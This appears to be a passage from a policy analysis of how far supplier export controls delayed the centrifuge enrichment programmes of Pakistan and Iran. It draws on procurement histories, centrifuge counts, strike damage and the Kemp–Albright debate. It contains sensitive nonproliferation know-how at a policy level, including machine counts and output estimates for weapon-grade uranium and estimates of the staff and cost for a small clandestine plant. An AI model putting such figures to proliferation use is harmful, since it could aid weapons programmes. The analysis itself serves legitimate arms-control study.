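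The United States also applied direct pressure by suspending aid in April 1979 under the Symington Amendment, which barred aid to countries that imported enrichment technology without adequate safeguards. This did not persuade Pakistan to change course, and by June the State Department no longer thought it could reverse construction of the enrichment plant. It would keep trying to block sensitive supplies, but its main aim was now to prevent a nuclear test.

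In March 1979 the American ambassador in Islamabad, Arthur Hummel, warned that suppliers' controls without sanctions would only "buy time". In November President Carter's envoy on non-proliferation, Gerard Smith, asked Britain, France, West Germany and the Netherlands to take a tougher line with Pakistan, and reported "little enthusiasm". Refusing an export licence was easier for these governments than quarrelling publicly with Pakistan, which may be why the supplier campaign outlasted the other measures.

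### Controls and American aid in the 1980s

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States also used Pakistan as a supply route to the Afghan resistance. In January 1980 the American defence secretary told China's leader, Deng Xiaoping, that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being. The Reagan administration then obtained a five-year waiver of the Symington Amendment and several billion dollars of economic and military aid for Pakistan, and agreed to sell it F-16 fighter-bombers.

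The demarches continued alongside the aid. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* explains that American officials believed export controls could "delay" the programme and even "set [it] back", but did not expect them to stop it. Summaries of State Department cables from 1981 and 1982 list attempted and completed Pakistani purchases in Belgium, Finland, Japan, Sweden and Turkey. Finland and Turkey were not among the twelve governments the United States had approached in November 1978, so Pakistan may have been moving to countries under less pressure.

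Turkey was particularly difficult. In March 1984, ACDA officials doubted that the Turkish government meant to do anything about exports of frequency converters, and a cable asking it to clarify its position was held up in the American bureaucracy (Burr, 2015, *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*).

American officials also disagreed about how hard to press Pakistan. In September 1984 Reagan wrote to General Zia that enriching uranium above 5% would be as serious as other steps he had already warned against. ACDA's director, Kenneth Adelman, had wanted an explicit threat to end aid, but the letter contained none. Zia's reply did not mention the 5% limit. In June 1986 Adelman wrote that Pakistan had exceeded it and was enriching uranium to levels high enough for "one or more nuclear devices". Reagan nonetheless certified to Congress that year that Pakistan did not possess a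 nuclear device, which allowed aid to continue. The United States ended aid in 1990, after the Soviet army had left Afghanistan.

The same priorities may have weakened enforcement. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to smuggle out krytrons, switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. After a plea bargain he was deported, a punishment that would have done little to deter other buyers. State Department lawyers had prepared to ask the Justice Department for vigorous prosecution, but a senior ACDA official later conceded that the department might have held back to avoid upsetting relations with Pakistan.

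Supporters of the aid argued that a better-armed Pakistan would feel less need for nuclear weapons. This was plausible, and Pakistan did refrain from testing until 1998, but it went on enriching uranium. The usual case for export controls is that they give other policies time to work, and in Pakistan the United States had largely stopped using its strongest other policy, the threat to withhold aid. The United States did not use whatever time the controls gained in the 1980s to end the enrichment programme.

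### The timeline Pakistan achieved

The dates below come mainly from Mian and colleagues and from Laufer. Several rest on claims by Khan, who liked to present his laboratory as fast and successful.

| Date | Stage | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 1974 | Decision to build a centrifuge plant | Later histories |
| August 1975 | First known purchases | Later histories |
| April or June 1978 | First uranium enriched | Accounts differ |
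| Early 1979 | First cascade, with 54 machines | Later histories |
| 1980 | Uranium enriched to a few percent | Khan |
| 1982 | Weapon-grade uranium, presumably in small samples | Khan |
| 1983 | No significant quantities of enriched uranium yet | US State Department |
| 1984 | Enough for a nuclear test | Khan |
| June 1986 | Enough for at least one device | ACDA |
| 1991 | About 3,000 machines in operation | An American official |

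Pakistan enriched its first uranium less than three years after its first known purchases. It took another six to eight years to produce enough for a weapon, depending on whether Khan's date or the American one is right. The supplier campaign was under way for nearly all of this second period, so if it delayed the programme, the delay should fall there.

It is hard to choose between the two dates for a weapon's worth of uranium because the output of Pakistan's centrifuges is uncertain. Mian and colleagues assume that Pakistan had about 1,000 working machines from 1983 to 1985 and that each produced 3 SWU a year. That would have been enough for about 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium annually, roughly what a simple weapon needs. But 3 SWU is the top of their range of 1 to 3 for the P-1, and Iran's copy has produced only about 0.8. At 1 SWU each, the same machines would have produced between 6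 and 7 kg a year and taken about three years to make enough for a weapon.

The higher output fits Khan's 1984 claim, while the lower one fits Adelman's 1986 memo. The lower one also agrees better with an August 1984 report in which the CIA judged that Pakistan would need at least two more years to produce a significant quantity. The uncertainty about when Pakistan reached this point is therefore about as large as the delay ACDA claimed.

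China apparently gave Pakistan 50 kg of HEU and 15 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride in 1982, according to Mian and colleagues. If that is right, Pakistan had enough HEU for about two weapons before its own plant could produce much. Controls on centrifuge parts could then have delayed Pakistan's own HEU production, but not its first weapon.

The plant also had technical problems in the first half of the 1980s. According to a 1986 report, two halls at Kahuta held about 7,000 centrifuges, but only about 1,000 were believed to be working. If those numbers are roughly correct, Pakistan had obtained parts for many more machines than it could run. Khan had left the Netherlands without the Dutch designs for preventing the vibrations that made centrifuges crash, so his engineers had to solve that problem themselves. They had trouble with P-1s in large cascades and got better results with the P-2, which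 was in mass production by the mid-1980s.

After 1991 the plant seems to have stopped growing. *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Koch and Topping, 1997) still put it at about 3,000 centrifuges and a capacity of at most 15,000 SWU a year, as in 1992. Component controls might explain this, but so might a shortage of uranium. Mian and colleagues put Pakistan's domestic uranium production at about 23 tonnes a year for most of the 1990s, and sanctions kept it from importing more for military use. From 1991 Pakistan said it was enriching only to about 5%. By Mian and colleagues' figures, a plant of 15,000 SWU a year making 5% uranium would use nearly 24 tonnes of natural uranium a year. Pakistan had stocks left from earlier years, but it would have had little reason to buy thousands more centrifuges that it could not keep supplied for long.

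### The cost of buying through front companies

In June 1999 Khan told the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Ahram* that his programme had depended mainly on front companies abroad, including some in Japan and Singapore. These companies bought equipment and passed it on to Pakistan for a commission of 15% to 25% of the original price, according to exportcontrols.info.

This is the most direct evidence that supplier controls raised the cost of Pakistan's programme. A buyer who could order openly from the manufacturer would not have needed most of these companies. But some of the commission would have paid for ordinary services such as finding suppliers and arranging transport. In the late 1980s, a trading company in Britain that Iraq secretly controlled usually took 5% for arranging purchases. The comparison is rough because Iraq owned that company and did not have to pay a stranger to take risks, but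 it suggests that secrecy and legal risk accounted for perhaps 10 to 20 percentage points of the commission Pakistan paid.

Khan's figure covers only purchases that succeeded. It leaves out deposits lost on failed orders, money spent on unusable parts, and the cost of making parts in Pakistan that nobody would sell. These expenses could easily have exceeded the commissions. Khan also had an interest in making the controls look like a minor nuisance, and nobody has published the programme's accounts.

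Even if the true cost was several times higher, Pakistan kept buying. By 1988 a Pakistani middleman in Britain had supplied at least 57 tonnes of maraging steel to Kahuta, so the plant evidently did not rely solely on the failed Pervez order.

According to Laufer, by the mid-1980s Khan was reportedly ordering twice as many components as his own programme needed and building a business out of the rest. He may still have been short of particular items, but a laboratory that could regularly order more than it needed no longer faced a general shortage of parts.

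### Purchases since 2000

Pakistan never became fully self-sufficient in centrifuge parts. In 1997 Koch and Topping credited Khan's laboratory with only "some ability" to make them and noted that much of its equipment had come from abroad. In 2009 Mian and colleagues wrote that Pakistan had learned to make maraging steel and some other components but had continued to import.

Pakistan was still importing equipment for its enrichment programme well into the 2010s. Albright, Burkhard and Pabian report in *Pakistan's Growing Uranium Enrichment Program* that government sources told them in the summer of 2015 that specialised equipment was arriving for an extension of the centrifuge programme at Kahuta. Satellite images showed a large new building there, which the paper describes as a probable enrichment plant. In late 2016 a European official told Albright and his colleagues that Pakistan had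 made more illicit nuclear-related purchases than either Iran or North Korea.

That remark comes from one unnamed official and covers every kind of nuclear purchase, including goods for reactors and weapons. It also refers to the number of transactions, and many small orders may matter less than one large one. Iran was a poor comparison in late 2016, since the nuclear agreement had just sharply restricted its programme. Still, the remark is evidence against the idea that Pakistan could by then make everything it needed.

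Pakistan's budget documents describe a separate enrichment plant, intended to make fuel for power reactors, with a planned cost of 14,248 million rupees (about $128 million). Of this, 5,571 million rupees, or about 39%, was for spending in foreign currency. Pakistan apparently still expected to spend that share abroad more than forty years after its first purchases.

The foreign share of the budget was not necessarily for centrifuges and could include construction machinery, electronics or other goods that almost any country would import for a large factory. Pakistan may also have been able to make some of the parts but found foreign ones better or cheaper. The budget therefore shows that Pakistan planned to depend on imports, but it does not show which imports Pakistan could not replace.

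Albright and colleagues expected the need for foreign goods to slow the project. By June 2017, Pakistan had spent only about 11% of the planned total and had postponed the opening from June 2018 to June 2022. But the government also cut the atomic energy commission's budget in 2017, so the slow progress cannot be attributed to supplier controls alone.

Pakistan built a large programme despite its dependence on imports. A video that Khan's laboratory made in 2000 shows thousands of centrifuges, probably P-2s, in a single hall. Controls introduced after those centrifuges were installed could perhaps slow an expansion or make repairs harder.

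### Which effects the evidence supports

Higher cost is the only one of the four possible effects for which there is direct evidence. Khan said what the front companies charged, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The total is unknown, but Pakistan evidently could afford it.

Slower growth is the next most likely effect. The campaign stopped some important shipments between 1978 and 1981, when Pakistan was trying to move from a few test machines to a working plant, and Williamson's examples included rotors and bellows. A refusal at that stage could well have delayed particular cascades. But the thousands of idle machines reported in 1986 suggest that, at least by then, Pakistan's engineers had more trouble running centrifuges than obtaining them.

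Pakistan first enriched uranium several months before the supplier campaign began, so the campaign cannot have delayed that step. It could have delayed the production of enough domestically produced HEU for a first weapon. The known dates are consistent with either a delay of a year or two or no delay at all.

Little evidence suggests that controls left Pakistan with weaker centrifuges. During the 1980s it replaced many of its aluminium-rotor P-1 centrifuges with the more productive steel-rotor P-2, although suppliers were trying to withhold the steel. It might have made the change sooner without the controls, but it had chosen to start with the P-1 before suppliers began refusing to sell it parts.

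## Iran's enrichment programme under supplier controls

Iran started about ten years after Pakistan and faced much tighter controls, yet it built a far larger plant. By May 2025 it had installed nearly 22,000 centrifuges, two-thirds of them more productive than the IR-1. This took forty years, and for most of that time the IR-1 was the only machine it ran in large numbers.

### Foreign parts and the first cascades

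Iran bought its first drawings and components from Khan's network in 1987, well before the NSG controlled dual-use goods, and kept buying through the 1990s. In 1995 it also tried to buy a complete centrifuge plant from Russia, but the United States persuaded Moscow to drop the sale.

Russia's refusal to supply an enrichment plant may have delayed Iran more than the loss of any single part. The plant would have come with proven machines and experienced operators, although it would also have been open to IAEA inspectors. Without it, Iran's engineers had to learn from drawings and second-hand P-1 parts. They worked in secret at Kalaye Electric, a site in eastern Tehran, and did not test an IR-1 successfully until the late 1990s.

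In August 2003 the IAEA announced that inspectors had found traces of highly enriched uranium at Natanz. Iran blamed the traces on contaminated equipment, which it admitted buying abroad. That October it gave the agency a dossier on its nuclear work but left out where it had obtained its centrifuge parts, according to a timeline by the American broadcaster KTVZ.

The UN banned supplies to Iran's enrichment programme in December 2006, in the middle of the first large expansion at Natanz. By then, Iran may already have had many of the parts it needed.

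### Machines installed, 2006 to 2025

The counts below come from IAEA reports, with those for the newer machines in 2021 and 2025 taken from the reports by Iran Watch. The February 2021 figures include machines that Iran was still installing. Iran Watch estimated most of the 2025 figures for the newer machines by multiplying the number of cascades at the main Natanz plant by an average number of machines per cascade.

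| Date | IR-1 | IR-2m | IR-4 | IR-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 164 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late 2007 | about 2,950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| November 2013 | more than 18,000 | about 1,160 | about 160 | a few under test |
| January 2016 | about 6,100 | in storage | a few under test | a few under test |
| February 2021 | about 6,100 | 690 | 300 | 302 |
| May 2025 | 7,260 | 7,060 | 4,321 | 3,256 |

Iran built IR-1 centrifuges in large numbers despite the controls. It added about 2,300 a year between April 2006 and November 2013, and the UN ban was in force for nearly all of that time.

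Iran's more advanced centrifuges were slow to appear, but their number then grew quickly. Iran first fed uranium into the IR-2m and IR-4 in 2009 and into the IR-6 in 2013, but in February 2021 it still had fewer than 1,300 of the three types combined. Over the next four and a quarter years it added more than 13,000, or about 3,100 a year, faster than its average for the IR-1. Some of these were IR-2ms that Iran had put in storage under the 2015 agreement, but it had stored fewer than 1,200.

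The newer machines raised Iran's enrichment capacity much more than they changed the number of machines. At 0.8 SWU a year each, the 18,000 IR-1s Iran had in 2013 could have produced at most about 14,400 SWU a year. In May 2025 Iran was enriching uranium with about the same number of machines, counting all types. They would have produced about 44,000 SWU a year by the Institute for Science and International Security's lower estimates for each model, or about 55,000 by Iran Watch's higher ones.

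Most of the difference between those totals comes from the IR-6. The institute's figures imply about 3.5 SWU a year for each machine, while Iran Watch uses 6.6. Iran Watch derived its figure from an arrangement at Fordow in 2022, in which two cascades of IR-6s made the low-enriched feed for a set of IR-1s. To supply enough feed, each IR-6 would have needed to produce at least 6.6 SWU a year. The method is reasonable if the IR-1s had no other feed and ran at their usual rate, but two well-run cascades may not be typical of the 2,552 IR-6s enriching uranium three years later.

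### Planned and achieved numbers

In 2004 the IAEA reported that Iran planned to install over 50,000 IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz. Years later, when Iran had just over 5,000 centrifuges in place, Defense Daily's *IAEA Report Says Iran Increases Number Of Centrifuges* still put the intended total at 55,000. Iran never installed much more than a third of that number. But 50,000 IR-1s would have produced about 40,000 SWU a year, and by May 2025, about twenty years after telling inspectors of the plan, Iran had probably passed that level with 18,000 machines. Most of this capacity came from models it had not yet developed in 2004.

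In December 2020, days after the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament passed a law requiring 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges by late 2021. Iran had 302 installed or on the way in February 2021. In May 2022, several months after the deadline, it had only a few hundred in place. It passed 1,000 sometime between then and early 2025, when more than 1,200 were enriching uranium at Fordow alone.

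Iran's missed target is weak evidence that it was short of parts. Parliament set the target in response to an assassination and sanctions, and may not have asked engineers what they could build. Iran may also have held machines back while governments negotiated a return to the 2015 agreement. Those talks began in early 2021, and in April 2022 negotiators claimed to be close to a deal, according to AFP's *Iran starts production at centrifuge component workshop* (2022). The IR-6 centrifuge was also unreliable, and Iran was still changing its bellows.

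Iran came closer to meeting its later plans. In November 2022 it said it would add 14 cascades of IR-6s at Fordow, which then had two. Going by Iran Watch's counts, eight of the 14 were in place by May 2025, and five of those were enriching uranium. In February 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran planned to add 18 cascades of IR-4s at Natanz. Eleven of these were in place by the end of May, though some may already have been there in February. Eleven cascades contain about 1,800 centrifuges, so Iran was probably drawing on a stock it had built up earlier.

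By May 2025 Iran had installed 14,637 advanced centrifuges (IR-2ms, IR-4s and IR-6s), but 3,930 of them were not enriching uranium. On the estimates above, those idle machines could have produced roughly as much as the IR-1 plant of 2013. Iran may have been holding them back to bargain with, or still connecting and testing them. In either case, a refused shipment of steel or carbon fibre would not have reduced enrichment output that summer.

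Supplier controls may have had more effect on the models after the IR-6. Iran claimed that its IR-8 and IR-9 had several times the output of an IR-6. It first fed uranium into the IR-8 in 2017 and the IR-9 in 2021, but in May 2025 it had only one of each installed. Iran may have been unable to get the fibre or bellows these machines needed, but the designs may equally have been poor. Iran also had little reason to hurry with them while it was building the IR-6 in large numbers.

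### Rival causes of the slow growth

Iran's agreements with other governments account for much of the time between its first tests of better centrifuges and their use in large numbers. The interim deal of November 2013 stopped Iran from installing more of them, and the 2015 agreement required it to take down those it had. Iran began to breach the limits only in mid-2019. The IR-2m was therefore under agreed limits for about five and a half of the sixteen years from 2009 to 2025, and the IR-6 for nearly half the time between its first tests in 2013 and 2025. According to the Jerusalem Post, large parts of the programme were frozen but not dismantled during the pauses of 2003 to 2007 and 2015 to 2018, while Iran secretly expanded other parts.

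Iran accepted these limits partly in return for relief from sanctions, mostly those on oil and banking. Nobody has shown that being refused centrifuge parts influenced its decision.

Technical problems are harder to separate from the effects of the controls, because a control can make a machine worse in ways that look like bad engineering. Iran had to build two or three IR-1s for every one it had expected to need because the machine's output was so low. It had copied an old design, partly with parts that Pakistan had discarded, because nobody would sell it a better one. The controls also weakened the IR-6 if its poor reliability came from bellows that Iran would not have chosen freely.

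Sabotage also delayed the programme. The attacks included the Stuxnet worm, an explosion at the Natanz assembly centre in July 2020 and a drone attack on the Karaj workshop in June 2021.

Leaving aside the effect of the limits Iran agreed to, a shortage of parts could most plausibly have held back the newer machines in two periods. The first ran from Iran's first uranium tests of the IR-2m until 2013, when it had about 1,000 of them. The second was the roughly three years after mid-2019 before Iran began expanding quickly. The controls cannot have caused all of these seven or eight years of delay, because Iran was also still developing the machines in the first period and repairing sabotaged workshops in the second. The evidence that the controls caused delay is stronger for the first period, when Iran was buying carbon fibre abroad and a UN report listed items it could not make.

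### Workshops and the imports behind them

The best-known of Iran's component factories was at Karaj, west of Tehran. After an attack on the factory in June 2021, Iran moved its equipment for making centrifuge parts to Isfahan, and the IAEA reported in January 2022 that the equipment was there. That April, AFP reported, Iran began making components at a new workshop in Natanz. Iran also repaired the Karaj site, which resumed making stationary centrifuge parts. Kalaye Electric had by then become a centre for developing and testing new models. Fordow, a plant that Iran built in secret inside a mountain to hold about 3,000 centrifuges, enriched uranium but is not known to have made them.

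Iran took about ten months to move from a damaged workshop to a new one at Natanz, and may have resumed some production sooner. It could do this because it still had trained staff, other workshops and much of the original equipment.

Outsiders seem to have underestimated how fast these sites could produce centrifuges. In June 2022, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran could produce several hundred advanced centrifuges a year at most, but Iran then installed thousands a year. Iran must have enlarged its assembly centre, assembled machines elsewhere or already had many in storage. Inspectors cannot tell which, because they have no access to the workshops.

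Besides foreign fibre and perhaps foreign steel, the workshops needed machine tools. According to *Preventing Iran’s Military Reconstitution*, a 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the few Iranian companies that build computer-controlled machine tools advertise that their machines use German or Japanese controllers. The study is about conventional weapons, and the atomic energy organisation may have had better equipment than the companies it describes. Still, it suggests that a country able to make its own rotors, and even some of its own machine tools, can depend on foreign companies for parts of those tools.

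### Damage since June 2025

The strikes of June 2025 hit the workshops as well as the enrichment plants. Israel bombed Kalaye Electric twice between 16 and 18 June, and attacked Karaj and the part of the Isfahan site where Iran had moved its component production. American bombs apparently went straight into the buried hall at Natanz. In December 2025, Albright said in a discussion published by the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) that the strikes had "really ripped apart the centrifuge manufacturing".

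Five months after the strikes, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso used satellite images to report, in *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, that Iran had not begun to clear the ruins at Karaj and had cleared only a narrow path through Kalaye Electric. They judged that Iran could not make centrifuges in significant numbers. The images show the condition of the buildings, but not what Iran had moved out before the strikes or was making at undiscovered sites.

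The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026), citing a footnote in an IAEA report, notes that they damaged the entrance buildings at Natanz and struck Karaj again. They may have seen something at Karaj worth hitting a second time, or they may have wanted to be thorough.

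Nobody outside Iran knows how many centrifuges are left. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate that the strikes destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000. That is almost exactly the number installed in May 2025, so by that estimate hardly any still worked. But according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, some probably survived.

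According to Iran Watch, a spinning centrifuge can wreck itself if the building shakes or the power fails suddenly, but an idle one is less vulnerable. Iran may therefore be able to salvage some of the 3,930 idle machines. It may also have had machines in storage. If it had made a tenth more than it installed after February 2021, it would have had about 1,300 spare. The tenth is an assumption, and no inspector has seen such a store.

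The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026) states that the agency could provide no information on Iran's current inventory of centrifuges or on whether Iran was still making them. Its inspectors have also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). In February 2026, Iran told the agency that the attacks had hit this plant too.

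### What limits rebuilding

On 27 October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that his agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild any of the damaged facilities (Business Standard, *Iran hasn't tried to repair nuclear sites hit in US strikes*, 2026). Earlier that year Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability (NDTV, *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026).

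There are some signs of activity, but none is conclusive. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) described a new roof on the frame of a ruined building that may once have been used for centrifuge manufacturing. In February 2026 the IAEA said it had seen work at Natanz and Fordow but could not confirm the work's purpose. Iran has also kept digging under Pickaxe Mountain, south of Natanz, where it plans a hall to assemble several thousand centrifuges a year. The tunnels were nearly finished as of November 2025, but Albright and colleagues noted that the hall would be useful only once Iran could make components again.

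A lack of parts may not be the main reason Iran had not rebuilt. After the Karaj attack, Iran had a new workshop running in ten months. Sixteen months after the June 2025 strikes, inspectors had not seen it repair any of the damaged facilities. Clearing rubble and putting up walls do not require controlled steel or carbon fibre, so Iran was either building somewhere else or choosing to wait.

Iran has good reasons to wait before rebuilding. Iran Watch, writing after the June 2025 strikes, stressed that Iran's air defences were weak, Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme, and many senior scientists were dead. A rebuilt factory would be easy to find and bomb. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*, from July 2025, adds that rebuilding would cost billions of dollars in a struggling economy. It argues that the outcome would depend on whether Iran wanted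 to spend the money, and that knowledge would not be the obstacle because Iran could eventually replace the scientists it had lost.

Albright and colleagues put more weight on imports. They expect Iran to need a wide variety of sanctioned goods, many of which are not centrifuge parts. To feed any future plant, Iran would have to rebuild its uranium hexafluoride factory at Isfahan, which had depended heavily on imported equipment. In the summer of 2025, Iran spread at least 19 large chillers from the cooling system at Natanz around the site, probably so that one strike could not destroy them all. Chillers are ordinary industrial machines, but Albright and colleagues consider these hard to replace.

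Other analysts think Iran has lost less. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* quotes Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations as saying in 2026 that "the capability is largely still there". She and Albright can both be right if "capability" includes knowledge, surviving machines and the stock of enriched uranium, while he is describing the ability to manufacture. According to the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026), American agencies' estimates after the June 2025 strikes also differed, ranging from a few months to two years, partly because the agencies were estimating different things.

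### Controls after the workshops and stocks are gone

The UN ban on supplying Iran's enrichment programme returned on 28 September 2025, though Iran considers it void (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026). The European Union and Japan tightened their own rules at the same time, and Japan's rules now cover machine tools wherever there is a risk of military use.

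These controls apply to a very different programme from the one Iran had in May 2025. In the delay formula, Iran then had a large C, because it had almost 4,000 spare machines and perhaps more in store, and a short T for most parts, because it could make them. If the strikes destroyed the stock and the workshops, C has fallen towards zero and T has grown, since Iran would have to equip a new workshop before it could replace a part that suppliers refused to sell. A refusal could now delay production, although it would have made no difference then.

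However, if fear of another attack keeps Iran from building for three years, then L, the time until it needs the part, is also three years, and Iran can spend that time collecting what it will need. Small, slow purchases are also harder for suppliers to notice than the rush of orders that Albright and colleagues' account of rebuilding would imply.

The effect also depends on how large a plant Iran wants. Replacing the 14,600 advanced machines it had in May 2025 would take nearly five years after its workshops reopened, at the production rate it achieved in the four years before the strikes. It would have to import material throughout, and a control that halved the rate would add almost another five years. But Iran Watch expects any future attempt to take place at small hidden sites, with about 1,000 to 3,000 machines in the examples it considers. Iran might be able to equip one of these with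 salvaged and stored centrifuges. In that case, component controls would not delay the plant that most worries other governments, though they could make broken machines difficult to replace.

Suppliers would also have to control different goods. Before the strikes, the most useful goods to control were maraging steel and carbon fibre. A country starting again also needs machine tools, furnaces, power supplies and cooling equipment, which have many legitimate buyers. CSIS found that Chinese machine tools have largely replaced German ones among Iran's imports and are good enough for most of its military needs, though centrifuge work may be more demanding.

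Component controls probably matter more than they did in May 2025 if Iran tries to rebuild on a large scale, but they matter little if it can fill a small plant with its remaining centrifuges. Albright and colleagues expect the return of UN sanctions to make it harder for Iran to import what it needs, but the effect on a large-scale rebuild depends on China, which disputes that the sanctions are in force.

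## Whether controls or weaknesses at home caused the delay

Suppliers refused parts to Pakistan and Iran while both countries were struggling to run the machines they already had, so their histories alone cannot show how much of the delay the refusals caused. Comparing them with other countries helps somewhat, because several built centrifuges without foreign assistance, while Libya received a great deal of it and built almost nothing.

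### Kemp's argument that a basic machine needs no controlled imports

The best-known argument that component controls no longer matter much comes from Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was one of Wood's co-authors. He claims that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign assistance or any material that suppliers could control. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret studies by the American and British governments. He also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

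Kemp argues that countries have become better able to build centrifuges, while the machine itself has stayed the same. In the 1950s a centrifuge required the best manufacturing tools of the day, but ordinary tools have long since surpassed those, and he says the technical barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries in his study acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts thirteen out of twenty that had no outside help, which is also about two-thirds (Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*).

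The plant could also be small. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp as writing that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build one that could produce a bomb's worth of uranium a year. Kemp thought it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

His most impressive example is the US Atomic Energy Commission's work on centrifuges. In 1958 the Commission recruited Zippe to reproduce his Soviet centrifuge at the University of Virginia. It then paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to build a faster machine and a cascade, partly to find out how easily other countries could do the same. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) quotes Kemp's account of the result. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people (less than 19 person-years of work)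 had mastered the machine, learned to make all its components in-house and run a cascade at 80% efficiency.

This team, however, could buy any metal or machine tool that American industry sold. Its success shows how few people the job takes when supplies are unrestricted, but a state under supplier controls would first have to find or make the materials. Building a plant also takes much more work than building a working cascade, and Union Carbide's own forecasts in 1960 and 1964 allowed even industrial countries at least five years to produce HEU.

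In 2017 Kemp published histories of nine countries that became able to make weapon material, although they are not known to have pursued a weapon at the time. Some of their programmes began with very few people. Australia's started with two and had three to six researchers during its first three years. Brazil's started with ten to twenty, and in 1987 its president announced that the country had enriched uranium.

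Australia, Italy and Sweden are an imperfect guide to a poor state under sanctions, because they were already industrialised and suppliers were not campaigning to block them. Kemp has to assume that a developing country today is about as capable as they were in the 1960s and 1970s. That seems reasonable for general engineering, but less so for a few special materials. The Dutch had to get strong enough aluminium from Switzerland in their early work, and high-strength aluminium is now on the NSG's dual-use list. A state that could not import it would have to make its own or accept a weaker machine.

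Brazil is a closer match, but it did not work entirely alone. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, a case study on exportcontrols.info, includes the recollections of Dietrich Hinze, co-owner of the German engineering company H+H Metalform. In 1987 he visited a Brazilian naval facility and saw engineers struggling to make steel centrifuge rotors on a machine his company had sold them for rocket parts. The following year a retired German rotor specialist told Hinze that he, too, was active in Brazil. By 2005 Brazil had spent about $250 million on development, more than twelve times Kemp's figure for a minimal plant, but by then the programme had grown to between 100 and 150 people and presumably aimed at much more than that.

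Kemp is cautious about the numbers in his notes to the 2017 study. He tested whether the average development time exceeded 15 months and got a p-value of 0.37, so his dates could not settle the question. He also checked whether earlier work on an older type of centrifuge made countries faster, and estimated a saving of 0.3 months, give or take 11.8. He wrote that he would ideally have compared each country's development time with its industrial strength and the priority it gave the project, but he had no budget or staff figures for most programmes. Using proxies for strength and priority would probably have given him more variables than countries.

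Even if the histories are representative, they are better evidence of whether controls can stop a programme than of how long controls delay one. As Jenkins points out, Kemp accepts that controls make the work more arduous, because a state has to develop the machine itself and find its own mistakes. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, drawing on Kemp's article, gives an average of two years for countries that developed a simple centrifuge by themselves (Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*). If a state that can import nothing needs about two years to build a basic machine, controls should not delay its first machine by much more than that. Iran took more than ten years to go from its first drawings to a successful test. On Kemp's figures, something other than controls must explain most of that time, unless Iran's engineers were much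 weaker than those in his sample.

### The case that controls cost years

David Albright and others who share his view hold that controls limited states to poor machines, exposed their programmes and delayed them by years. They do not claim that controls stop everyone. Blackford, who worked at Albright's institute and drew on his ideas, asked readers to imagine a world in which every supplier assumed that if it did not sell something, someone else would.

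Without controls, a state would have no reason to spend two years on a basic machine. It could order a modern plant from an established company, along with training and spare parts. The delay caused by controls is the difference between how long that would take and how long the state's programme takes under them. This delay could be large even if Kemp is right about basic machines. None of the countries in his study shows what a determined proliferator would have achieved if Urenco or its rivals had been willing to sell it a whole plant.

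Kemp most readily accepts the part of this case that concerns the quality of the machines. According to Nextgov, he considers controls useful for limiting the spread of higher-performance centrifuges and against other routes to a weapon. The two sides disagree about how much a better centrifuge matters. On the figures used earlier for Pakistan, making 20 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year takes about 3,750 machines as weak as the IR-1, or 600 that produce 5 SWU each. A government that wants only one or two weapons may accept the larger number, and Kemp thinks even a basic plant would be very hard to detect.

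Albright's side has better evidence that controls help expose secret programmes. A state that could buy openly would not need a smuggling network, which intelligence agencies can infiltrate. According to Montgomery, American and British intelligence knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya. They had infiltrated his network so thoroughly that they could follow centrifuge parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, which was intercepted in 2003. Blackford notes that many people credit the interception with persuading Libya's leader to reveal much more about his programme. Spies rather than licensing officials did most of this work, and some countries outside the network hid their programmes quite well. Still, intelligence agencies probably could not have followed the parts if Libya had been able to make them at home.

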